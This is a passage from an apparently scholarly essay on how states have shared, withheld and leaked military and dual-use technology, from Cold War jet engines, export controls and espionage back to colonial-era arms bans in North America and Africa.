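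### The jet engines of 1946

Britain had made a similar mistake when it sold jet engines to the Soviet Union. In 1946 the Soviets asked to buy Nene and Derwent engines from Rolls-Royce, which then made the best jet engines in the world. Soviet aircraft designers were mostly using copies of captured German engines, which were much weaker and wore out quickly. Stafford Cripps, the minister in charge of trade, supported the sale. Britain was short of money after the war and wanted Soviet timber and grain, and the two countries had been allies until the year before. Officials no longer regarded the engines as secret. The government allowed the sale on the understanding that the engines were not for military use, and Rolls-Royce delivered about 55.

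Soviet engineers took the Nene apart, worked out what its alloys contained and put a copy into production without a licence. The new MiG-15 fighter used first the British engines and then the copies. It appeared in the Korean War in November 1950, on the opposite side from British troops, and outclassed the British Meteor jets flown there by an Australian squadron.

The Soviet Union reverse-engineered the Nene, an exception to the Bucy panel's rule that reverse engineering rarely uncovers methods of manufacture. The engine's design was simple and sturdy, and the Soviets had a large aircraft-engine industry and plenty of samples to take apart. Soviet designers were also developing their own engines and would probably have matched the Nene in time, so the sale shortened the lead held by Britain and its allies by perhaps a few years, a period that included the Korean War.

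Kroenig's theory covers only nuclear assistance, but his conditions would have favoured refusal here too, since Britain relied on American money and no longer shared an enemy with the Soviet Union. British ministers disagreed in 1946, partly because they had not yet given up on the wartime alliance. A holder can only act on its own estimate of N, and the ministers' estimate was badly out of date within four years.

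### Reactors in return for restraint

Some holders give technology in exchange for a promise of restraint. The best-known example is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. Until then, American law had forbidden almost any sharing of nuclear technology. But the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, and other countries would soon be able to sell reactors, so withholding the technology was becoming less effective. Under the new policy, the United States offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on the job of inspecting their facilities.

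The bargain failed most conspicuously in India. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water to run it, and India promised both countries that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. In 1974 India exploded a bomb made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) concluded that India was part of a pattern. It examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, and found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed. The effect was strongest in countries that also faced a military threat, but it held even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. The suppliers did not intend this.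 In a companion article, Fuhrmann found that governments mainly use civilian help to strengthen allies, befriend the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, support other democracies. So powerful states that would never help anyone build a bomb have given civilian help for some of the same reasons that led France to help Israel.

Other scholars disputed the finding. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as the finding, and Kroenig found no evidence in his book that ordinary civilian help spreads nuclear weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) compared countries that had nuclear power programmes, or were building their first power reactors, with countries that had neither. The first group was not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that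 did seek them, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Miller agreed that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argued that it also makes building one politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch the country's continuing purchases from foreign firms, as well as its reactors and research centres, which are easy to find. The country also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller added that these obstacles exist largely because governments worried from the start that nuclear power would spread the bomb, and acted on that worry.

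The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted civilian agreements and Miller counted power programmes. India got its plutonium from a research reactor, which alone would not put a country in Miller's first group. The causation in Fuhrmann's result may also run partly the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civilian agreements. Even so, Miller's argument explains why the terms of a gift matter. A promise alone did little to restrain India, and dependence on the supplier works better when there are also inspectors.

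American terms for nuclear cooperation have become stricter. By law, a country that signs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States must now accept international inspections and protect the material against theft. It also needs American consent before it enriches, reprocesses or passes on what it receives, as New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains. American diplomats also try to persuade recipients to buy reactor fuel on the market rather than make their own. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates went further and made a binding promise not to enrich or reprocess at all, which supporters call the "gold standard". Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, judged that American efforts to limit fuel-making had been far from consistent, but thought that sticking to this standard might help.

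### Locks for an enemy's bombs

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Without the code, a thief or a rebellious officer cannot set the weapon off. The holder of such a lock should be willing to share it, even with an enemy, because it doesn't make the bomb more powerful and an unauthorised explosion anywhere could start a war. N should therefore be negative in the calculation. Yet the United States has shared these locks with some nuclear powers and withheld them from others, even when its own officials thought sharing would be worthwhile.

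*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four cases. The United States shared simple locks with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, and complex ones with Russia between 1994 and 2007. It withheld complex ones from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after September 11, 2001. Ding argues that complex devices, unlike simple ones, take trust and regular contact between engineers to transfer.

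The early American locks were little more than combination locks, and an official could explain the principle in a conversation. Later versions are part of the weapon's internal electronics and can disable it after too many wrong codes. Fitting one requires knowing a good deal about the weapon, and much of the skill involved is tacit. An American engineer who helped would risk revealing American designs, while the recipient would have to worry that the Americans were learning how to switch its weapons off.

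American and Russian weapons laboratories had the necessary contact. Their scientists began visiting each other as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and in December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to cooperate on the safety and security of warheads. Exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories started only in the mid-1990s and ended a few years later, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The United States paid for training, fences and detection equipment in Pakistan, but Pakistani officials, some of whom feared that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch, kept American experts away from the weapons themselves.

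Fear of political backlash is an alternative explanation, but it seems to fit the record poorly. Few politicians want to defend helping an enemy with its nuclear weapons, so sharing should have been hardest with the Soviet Union of 1961 to 1963, during the Berlin Wall and Cuban missile crises, and easier with Pakistan, an American partner against al-Qaeda. Yet the United States shared with the Soviet Union.

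The United States may also have worried that helping would encourage proliferation. A government with reliable locks might feel safe enough to spread its weapons among more units or keep them ready to fire. Helping a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty might also look like a reward for staying out. These concerns could explain the refusal to help Pakistan, but not why the United States treated China differently from Russia, since the treaty recognises both as nuclear powers.

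Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but four cases are too few to rule out every alternative. Russia had thousands of warheads and a collapsing economy in the 1990s, so the United States had far more reason to worry about theft there than in China. Contact between engineers also depends on politics. The exchanges with China ended because of a scandal in Washington, so politics may have prevented the transfer after all, by cutting off the contact it required.

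If Ding is right, a holder that may one day want to share complex safety technology has to build contact with the other side's engineers well beforehand. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries to the centre for a two-day unofficial meeting.

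## How withheld technology gets out

A holder who decides against sharing still has to stop the technology from escaping through people, equipment and trade.

### Spies and departing employees

In the most familiar kind of leak, an insider passes documents to a foreign government. Between 1978 and 1981 William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, gave material on advanced American radars and missiles to Polish intelligence, and Poland shared it with the Soviet Union. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimated that Bell had advanced Soviet technology by about five years. Soviet spies had done something similar with the atomic bomb in the 1940s.

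Many other leaks come from people who are changing jobs. David Lee, a technical director at the American paint company Valspar, downloaded trade secrets to a thumb drive after accepting a job as vice-president at a competitor's office in Shanghai. Police arrested him before he could deliver them. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, consider this method typical. They collected 164 publicly disclosed attempts to steal secrets from American firms. The thief delivered the information in 126 of them, and investigators attributed about four-fifths of the attempts to China.

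Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue was about 40 percent lower than expected from the record of other firms in the same industry. Firms had no such drop when the thief failed, as Lee did. This is good evidence that losing the secret caused the damage, although firms with poor security may also have been badly run in other ways. The losses were largest in industries that spend little on research, perhaps because a stolen method stays valuable for longer there.

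Employees also carry away what they remember, as Samuel Slater did when he took English cotton-spinning to America. A company can search an engineer's laptop on her last day, but she can still redraw its designs from memory and teach her skills to her next employer's staff. According to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), two former members of the Rosenberg spy ring, which had passed American military secrets to the Soviet Union, later set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. Their work there was probably worth more than any document they had stolen.

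### Secrets that many people share

Suppose 100 people know a secret, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in any year. Each person then has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping it for the year. The chance that all 100 keep it is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 61 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is 39 percent. Over five years it is 92 percent. If only ten people knew the secret, the figures would be 5 percent and 22 percent. For n people, t years and a yearly chance p,

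chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak. But colleagues have the same managers, pay and grievances, so leaks tend to cluster. Suppose half of all laboratories are contented and nobody there ever leaks, while in the unhappy half each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking each year. The average is still 0.5 percent, but a laboratory picked at random now has only a 32 percent chance of a leak in one year and a 50 percent chance in five. The chance stays at about 50 percent after that, because almost all the unhappy laboratories have already had a leak and the contented ones never will.

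The formula is also too optimistic because it ignores staff turnover and hacking. People who leave still know the secret, and their replacements have to learn it. If ten of the 100 are replaced each year, the five-year figure rises from 92 to 95 percent. A hacker can also copy everything from a shared computer without help from a disloyal employee.

But most of the 100 may know only part of the secret. The formula gives the chance that something gets out, which is usually higher than the chance that a recipient gets the whole technology. Holders divide secrets among teams for this reason, though people make slower progress when they can't discuss their work with each other.

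### How the Cold War embargo worked

CoCom, the allied committee on exports to Communist countries, began work in Paris in 1950. It had no founding treaty, and Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a "gentlemen's agreement". Its members kept three secret lists of restricted goods: nuclear items, munitions, and industrial goods with military uses. Each country's published controls nevertheless revealed much of what was on the lists.

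Any CoCom member could stop the committee from restricting a new item. It could also block another member's sale of a listed item to a Communist country, except for roughly the less sensitive half of the industrial list, where each government could decide for itself. The United States generally wanted longer lists than Western Europe and Japan, which had more trade with the Soviet bloc to lose.

CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff, an annual budget of around $500,000 and no power to punish anyone. Each government licensed and policed its own exporters and decided whether to bring a sale to the committee, so one member could easily supply what another was withholding. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten presses for shaping metal. The US government first refused because the presses could help Soviet aircraft makers, then changed its mind because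 similar machines were available from France. French firms had exported such machines to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom. But France never admitted this, so CoCom turned down the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were not members. They sold some of the listed goods themselves, and traders routed goods from elsewhere through them.

A front company poses as an ordinary customer, takes delivery and sends the goods on to a buyer who could not have got a licence. This works because the licensing officer sees only the buyer named on the form. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, at one time had more than 75 firms in six Western countries, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In 1983 he used companies in South Africa and West Germany to buy seven large American computers, which the Soviet Union wanted for designing microchips.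 Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment on its way east. Smugglers of AI chips now use similar chains of companies.

Traders like Mueller worked for a fee and did their own planning, so Soviet officials ran little risk. US officials counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had taken part in such diversions, and assumed there were others.

### The Farewell documents

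For most of the 1970s American officials had only hints of how much technology the Soviet Union was collecting. Weiss, who worked on the problem at the White House, recalls that a Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated stolen technology, began working for French intelligence under the code name Farewell. He supplied about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 KGB officers collecting technology in the West. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov that July.

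The Office of the Secretary of Defense described the Soviet system for acquiring Western technology in a 1985 paper that did not name its source. Soviet weapons designers asked for particular Western items. A government body called the Military Industrial Commission compiled their requests into a list, set a maximum price for each item and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence or another collector. The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year, then worth roughly $1.4 billion, for purchases. One entry on the list was for technical documents on an IBM computer that Soviet engineers were using as the model for their own.

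Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors brought back more than 400,000 documents and 30,000 pieces of equipment. About 90 percent of the documents they gathered each year were unclassified, such as conference papers and NASA reports. Still, the KGB, military intelligence and their East European partners supplied about 90 percent of the items that Soviet officials considered most valuable.

It is less clear how often the collectors got what they were asked for. The 1985 paper reports that they at least partly met about a third of all requests each year. Weiss puts the figure at two-thirds to three-quarters for the KGB's technology officers. The two figures may measure different things, since Weiss gives a total for one organisation and the paper gives a yearly rate for the whole system.

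The collectors had some successes. Soviet designers estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them about five years. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor and even kept its part number. But Soviet managers tended to exaggerate such savings to make themselves look good. Although the thefts seem to have improved Soviet weapons, new ones took about as long as before to reach the troops.

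Estimates of the overall effect differ widely. The 1985 paper concluded that illegally acquired manufacturing equipment had helped reduce the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, later wrote that the Soviet Union was 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics. Neither estimate was neutral, since the Pentagon was campaigning for tighter export controls and Sagdeev was explaining why his country had fallen behind.

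Once the CIA had the shopping list, Weiss proposed supplying the Soviets with goods that looked genuine but would fail later. By his account, faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and defective plans disrupted a tractor factory. Even if the Soviet Union discovered the scheme, its engineers would have to distrust all the other technology it had stolen. Weiss is not an impartial judge of his own idea, but the reasoning is sound. Recipients do not have to check every drawing for sabotage when the supplier shares the technology willingly.

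### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of the embargo began with another leak. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the KGB, warned the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Quieter propellers need very smooth blades with complicated curves. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation looked for machines that could cut such blades and approached a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. The firm brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for about $17 million, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers to guide them.

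CoCom barred the sale of machines that could control a cutting tool along three or more axes (directions of movement). These machines controlled nine. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine got its licence by telling the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a different, two-axis model for a civilian electricity company in Leningrad. Kongsberg got its licence by telling the Norwegian government that its computers were for this simpler machine. The inspectors accepted the forms, and the machines went to a shipyard.

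To CoCom's members this was a leak, but the buyer received much of what a legitimate customer would get. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to install the machines, Soviet engineers visited Japan to inspect them, and the contracts included five years of service. In the earlier rough calculation, T, the share of the full effect that a leak delivers, must have been close to 1.

The two companies also had little reason to consider N, the loss to the holder, because Western navies would bear it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a law firm that investigated for Toshiba found that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorised the sale.

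Accounts conflict on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the Japanese trading firm tried blackmail, was refused, and wrote to CoCom. In another, American officials noticed that Soviet submarines were getting quieter and worked out what had happened. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a memoir by a CIA analyst who worked on the case, recounts that Japan repeatedly denied American allegations from 1986 and admitted the violation only in mid-1987, after the press had reported it. Japan then banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year and planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80.

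People still dispute how much damage the sale did. One Pentagon official thought it had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25–30 billion to counter. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The CIA analyst noted that many in the Defense Department were using the evidence to argue for more money for submarines, which gave them a reason to favour large figures. The Soviet navy was also making its submarines quieter by its own efforts, so nobody can attribute the whole improvement to the milling machines.

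### What spying was worth to East Germany

East Germany provides better evidence because its foreign intelligence service logged every item that its informants sent from abroad, in a database that researchers can now read. Most such records disappear with the government that kept them, but this database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate what the stolen information was worth.

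The database lists 189,725 items for 1970 to 1989, each with its date, source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match items to industries. They then calculated total factor productivity, a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, for each industry in East and West Germany. If spying helped, the East should have gained ground on the West in the industries where it had recently stolen more. They adjusted for research spending and how far behind each industry had started.

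An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points. A few high-quality items accounted for most of the effect, and industries that were already close to the Western level benefited most.

The spies may have targeted industries that were about to improve anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only information from informants already in place at the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of particular informants. Neither should depend much on an industry's later prospects, and both gave slightly larger effects than the original analysis. East German spying also did not predict the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects trends within West German industry.

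In the published version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, an industry that was 40 percent as productive as its Western counterpart would have been about 35 percent as productive without the spying. The spying helped noticeably but left most of the gap in place.

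Espionage also had a drawback, because East German industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called it "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. East Germany reverse-engineered IBM's leading computer of the 1960s but found it far harder to make an advanced memory chip in the 1980s.

The estimate may not apply to other countries. East Germany had a planned economy under an embargo, so spying replaced much of the trade and investment through which technology normally spreads. Its spies also shared a language with their targets.

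### Copying a bomber and copying a jet fighter

Even a complete example of a technology is useful only to a recipient who can copy it. The United States refused a Soviet request for B-29 bombers. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber.

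Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. American factories used sheet metal in thicknesses set in fractions of an inch, which Soviet mills did not make, so the engineers had to recalculate the weight and strength of many parts. They fitted Soviet engines descended from an American design that the Soviet Union had licensed in the 1930s. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947, less than five years after the first B-29, and Soviet factories built more than 800. By then jet fighters were making such bombers obsolete, but the Tu-4 gave the Soviet Union an aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb.

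*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this kind of copying no longer works for the most advanced weapons. Its example of successful imitation is the British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906, which Germany soon matched. China, by contrast, has struggled for decades to build fighters equal to American ones, despite extensive spying. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. Modern fighters have so many interacting parts, with such small margins for error, that a thief with the plans still has to solve most of the original designers' problems and saves little time or money.

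Jet engines illustrate the problem. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) explains that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. Much of the skill needed to reach such reliability is tacit. An article by the same writers in War on the Rocks quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The Pentagon's 1985 paper had similarly predicted that Soviet engineers would copy microchips much more slowly once they had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the steps of manufacture.

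The argument has weak points, and Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) published a reply to it in the same journal. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China began its fighter programme from much further behind, so some of the difference may come from the countries rather than the weapons. Foreign technology also seems to have helped China a good deal. Testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributed the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing and to foreign components and technology, both bought and stolen.

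China has also advanced since 2019. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities*, an opinion article, argues that it has caught up with the West or overtaken it. Even if that is true, Gilli and Gilli could still be right that imitation is costly and that stealing the plans was no shortcut, if China caught up mainly through its own expensive research. But a country can threaten a rival without copying its best fighter. It may do better to build missiles that can destroy the airfields and aircraft carriers the fighters depend on.

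### Invention after the news gets out

A holder who stops every theft may still give away the fact that the technology is possible. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle maker, Hans Lipperhey, showed his government a telescope and asked for a patent. Galileo heard about the device in Italy the following year and built one without seeing the original. Within months he had made a much more powerful version. He knew from the news that the problem could be solved with lenses, which was enough for someone with his skill.

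Denial can also encourage invention, because a factory that can no longer buy foreign machines has a reason to pay someone at home to build them. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) reviewed controls on dual-use technology during and after the Cold War in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*. They found that efforts to deny nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology after the Cold War slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and spurred some to develop their own.

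A country denied a technology may fail to steal it or build its own. In 1974 President Nixon prohibited the export of the largest American computers to Communist countries. According to Weiss, who led the study behind that decision, the KGB never obtained designs for a supercomputer and Soviet scientists could not build one on their own.

### Leaks and secrets that nobody recorded

Historians know about Toshiba's machines because somebody exposed the sale, and about the Soviet shopping list because Vetrov betrayed it. Kao and Tadepalli warn that their 164 cases include only thefts that someone detected and made public, and that the typical theft may be quite different. Because undetected thefts are missing from the record, controls look more effective than they were.

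Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect. People rarely write books about secrets that nobody stole, or about foreign buyers who were refused a licence and gave up. Failed copies are also less famous than successful ones such as the Tu-4. A historian who collects well-known cases will therefore find many leaks and few examples of successful secrecy, whatever the true proportion.

Delay is even harder to measure, because the historical record contains the date a rival acquired a technology but not the date it would have done so without the ban or the leaks. Suppose a rival acquires a technology eight years after the holder. If it would have bought the technology within three years without a ban, the ban gained the holder five years. If it would have needed eight years anyway because its industry wasn't ready, the ban gained nothing. If it would have needed twelve years without its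 spies, leakage shortened the holder's lead by four years.

Glitz and Meyersson could estimate what would have happened without the theft because East Germany stole more in some industries than in others. Nobody has an equally good comparison for CoCom as a whole, since the embargo covered the entire Soviet bloc at once and the countries not under embargo had different economies.

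## Keeping weapons from weaker peoples

Arms bans are much older than CoCom, and many aimed to stop a weaker neighbour from becoming dangerous rather than to slow an industrial rival. Colonial governments applied such bans to similar guns in many places, with very different results, so their record helps show why some bans held and others failed.

### Smiths, shipwrights and galleys

One of the oldest accounts is in chapter 13 of the first book of Samuel, in the Hebrew Bible. The Philistines dominate the Israelites, and there is no smith in Israel because the Philistines do not want the Israelites to make swords or spears. Israelite farmers have to pay the Philistines to sharpen their ploughshares and axes. On the day of battle, King Saul and his son Jonathan are the only Israelites who have a sword or spear.

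The passage does not mention iron, though writers often call this a monopoly on iron. The Philistines controlled the craftsmen and charged the Israelites for sharpening while keeping the skill to themselves. Israelites wrote the account long afterwards and had reason to exaggerate the odds against their own side, so it is weak evidence that the ban was complete. The price given for sharpening, a *pim*, does seem to be an old detail. The word puzzled translators until archaeologists dug up small stone weights marked with it.

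In September 419 the Roman emperors Honorius and Theodosius II also tried to restrict a skill, setting the death penalty for anyone who taught shipbuilding to barbarians who did not already know it. The fuller version of the law in the Theodosian Code, a collection of imperial laws, shows that some men had already done so. The emperors pardoned them at the request of the bishop of Chersonesus, a port in Crimea, but threatened them with death if they did it again. The law could not prevent barbarians from capturing a port. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage with its harbour and ships, and in 455 a Vandal fleet carried the army that plundered Rome.

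In 1179 the Third Lateran Council, an assembly of Catholic bishops, condemned Christians who sold arms and wood to the Muslim powers that crusaders were fighting, or who served as captains or pilots on Muslim galleys. These powers were not weak, but Egypt had little timber of its own. Under Canon 24, in *Concilium Lateranum III*, offenders would be excommunicated and lose their property, and anyone who captured them could keep them as slaves. The English translation refers to "wood for helmets", but the Latin word can also mean galleys, which makes more sense. The bishops ordered churches in seaports to repeat the excommunication often, so they presumably expected the trade to continue.

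Later popes extended the ban to almost any dealings with the enemy by sea, and Venice complained that it lived by shipping and commerce, not farming. In 1198 Innocent III, in *License to Venice to Trade With The Saracens*, let the Venetians carry other goods to Egypt for the time being. He still prohibited arms, iron, ships and timber, along with flax, pitch and rope, which have many peaceful uses but are essential to a navy. His letter is an early example of a control list for dual-use goods, and Venice's complaint is an early example of an exporter lobbying for fewer restrictions.

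### Guns in colonial North America

European colonies in North America began forbidding gun sales to Native Americans within a few years of their founding. Charles I banned such sales in New England in 1630, and in 1639 the Dutch colony of New Netherland, on the Hudson River, made them punishable by death. The colonists feared that people whose land they were taking would use the guns against them.

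By the mid-1640s the Mohawks, who lived near the Dutch trading post at what is now Albany, nevertheless had several hundred muskets. The historian David Silverman explains why in *Thundersticks* (2016). Native hunters wanted guns in exchange for their furs, and Dutch, English, French and Swedish traders were competing for their business. A colony that enforced its ban lost the furs, and often a military ally, while the guns arrived from a neighboring colony. Native leaders understood this and maintained relations with several suppliers. Individual traders had even less reason to hold back, because they kept the profit on the furs while the danger fell mostly on frontier farmers.

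In 1659 Virginia's assembly gave up trying to keep guns from the Indians and allowed anyone to sell to them. It complained that neighbouring colonies, both English and foreign, were selling the Indians as many guns as they could buy and taking Virginia's beaver trade. It reasoned that allowing sales would make the colony richer and no less safe. The argument that "they will get it anyway" was much stronger here than it is for stolen blueprints, because a musket from a Dutch trader worked as well as one from Virginia.

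Native communities learned to cast bullets, replace flints and repair gun locks, but they did not make gunpowder and still depended on colonists for it. In King Philip's War of 1675–76, the Wampanoag leader Metacom, known to the English as King Philip, and his allies used modern flintlock muskets to destroy a number of New England towns. New York's governor then cut off their supply of powder from Albany and encouraged the Mohawks to attack them. In Silverman's account, the resulting shortage was a major cause of their defeat.

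A ban was easier to enforce when there was only one supplier, but it could provoke the people it was aimed at. After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, the Native nations around the Great Lakes could no longer turn to the French for gunpowder. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, reduced their supply, which they needed for hunting as well as war. The cutback was one of the grievances behind Pontiac's War of 1763, in which Native forces captured several British forts. The British soon relaxed the restrictions.

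### The rules of the Brussels Act

In 1890 the colonial powers tried to end this kind of competition in Africa with a supplier agreement, like the one CoCom's members later made for the Soviet bloc. Seventeen governments signed the *General Act* in Brussels on July 2, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Russia and the United States. Apart from the colonial powers, the only signatories that ruled in sub-Saharan Africa were the Congo Free State, which was the private domain of King Leopold II of Belgium, and the Sultan of Zanzibar. The Sultan's two delegates, Sir John Kirk and William Goehring, also represented Britain and Germany.

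The arms rules covered a zone between latitudes 20° north and 22° south, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, and the islands within 100 nautical miles of the coast. The zone ran roughly from the southern Sahara to the northern edge of present-day South Africa.

Anyone who brought guns into the zone had to store them in a public warehouse at his own expense and could not take them out without official permission. Officials had to refuse permission for rifles, magazine guns (which hold several cartridges) and breech-loaders (which load from the rear and fire much faster than older guns), and for the parts and cartridges of all three. The official British translation in The London Gazette (1892) calls these weapons "arms of precision".

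Officials could release only two things for sale: flintlocks with unrifled barrels and ordinary "trade powder". A flintlock sets off its powder with a spark from a piece of flint. An unrifled barrel lacks the spiral grooves that spin a bullet, so the gun is inaccurate beyond short range. European armies had stopped using such guns about half a century earlier. Local officials decided where traders could sell them, and had to exclude any region where the slave trade continued. Every six months the traders had to list where their guns and powder had gone and what remained in store.

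These limits did not apply to the colonial governments' own forces. Officials could also license a rifle to a traveller for self-defence, or to a person who gave sufficient guarantees that he would not pass it on. They had to register and stamp each licensed gun, and the licence lasted up to five years. A government that held the coast had to let arms through to another signatory's inland territory if the other signatory certified that they were not for sale.

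Each government applied the rules in its own territory. Britain drew up a *Model Ordinance to carry out the General Act of the Brussels Conference* for its colonies to fill in and enact. The Act had a large escape clause, because governments had to ban imports only so far as "the present state of their frontiers" allowed.

### Ending the slave trade or disarming Africans

The signatories justified the arms rules by citing the "pernicious and preponderating part" that guns played in slave raids and in wars between African peoples. They had evidence. On the upper Zambezi, for instance, Luvale raiders had been taking slaves from Lunda neighbours who had fewer guns. Many anti-slavery campaigners sincerely wanted to stop the supply of guns, and the ban on selling even flintlocks in slaving regions gave them part of what they wanted.

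The governments had other reasons too. Miers (1971), in *Notes on the Arms Trade and Government Policy in Southern Africa*, reports that Germany mainly wanted to keep guns from rebels in its East African protectorate. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, at first worried that a ban would leave Africans defenceless against slave raiders and against Europeans seeking mining and land concessions, but he came to support limits on modern weapons to prevent Arabs in East Africa from arming against the Europeans.

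The rest of the Act supports the same conclusion. Its list of the best means of ending the slave trade starts with colonial administration, continues with forts, railways, steamboats, telegraph lines and mobile columns of troops, and ends with restricting guns. *Zoning Control* (2022), a legal history of the Act, argues that its zones enabled colonialism "in the guise of humanitarian ideals".

The line between flintlocks and rifles is probably the best evidence of the governments' priorities. The surest effect of banning rifles was to keep Africans far behind colonial troops, who were just then receiving magazine rifles. Even a purely humanitarian treaty might have banned rifles first, since a raider with a rifle is more dangerous than one with a flintlock. But most raiders already had muskets, and in regions with no slave trade the ban did nothing directly for slavery's victims. Later policy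 is also consistent with military advantage having been a priority. In 1908 several of the powers agreed to suspend all gun sales to Africans for four years in part of the zone, including sales of flintlocks.

The exemption also served commercial interests. Gunmakers in Liège, Belgium, sent Africa about two-thirds of the outdated weapons they remodelled. In 1890, according to Miers, they had 300,000 to 400,000 guns in stock, worth only five or six francs each, that they could sell nowhere else. The gunmakers themselves called these guns shoddy. A total ban would have ruined this trade, but the exemption left a market for the flintlocks.

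### How Ethiopia got its rifles

Ethiopia lay within the zone, yet by 1896 it had one of the best-equipped armies in Africa. Some of its guns came from Egyptian armies it had defeated. *Remington Rolling Blocks in the Horn of Africa* (1994) recounts how American weapons flooded the Nile Valley after the Civil War, which left US gunmakers with factories but few customers. Egypt armed its troops with Remington breech-loaders and invaded Ethiopia in 1875 and 1876. It lost both times and left thousands of rifles to the army of the Ethiopian emperor, Yohannes IV.

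Italy, meanwhile, was expanding inland from the Red Sea, and it armed Menelik, king of the Shewa region and a rival of Emperor Yohannes. In return for the guns, Menelik stayed neutral between Yohannes and the Italians, according to McLachlan's *Armies of the Adowa Campaign 1896*. Yohannes died in 1889 after a battle with Sudanese forces, and Menelik became emperor. He signed a treaty that gave Italy some northern territory and recognised its colony of Eritrea, in exchange for money and military supplies. The Italian government claimed that the treaty also made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, but the Ethiopian version did not include this, and Menelik repudiated the treaty.

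Italy had armed Menelik for much the same reason that France later helped Israel: they shared an enemy, in this case Yohannes. Menelik kept the guns after Yohannes died. Italy even gave him a legal advantage when, claiming to act for Ethiopia abroad, it announced that Ethiopia had joined the Brussels Act, which let governments arm their own forces.

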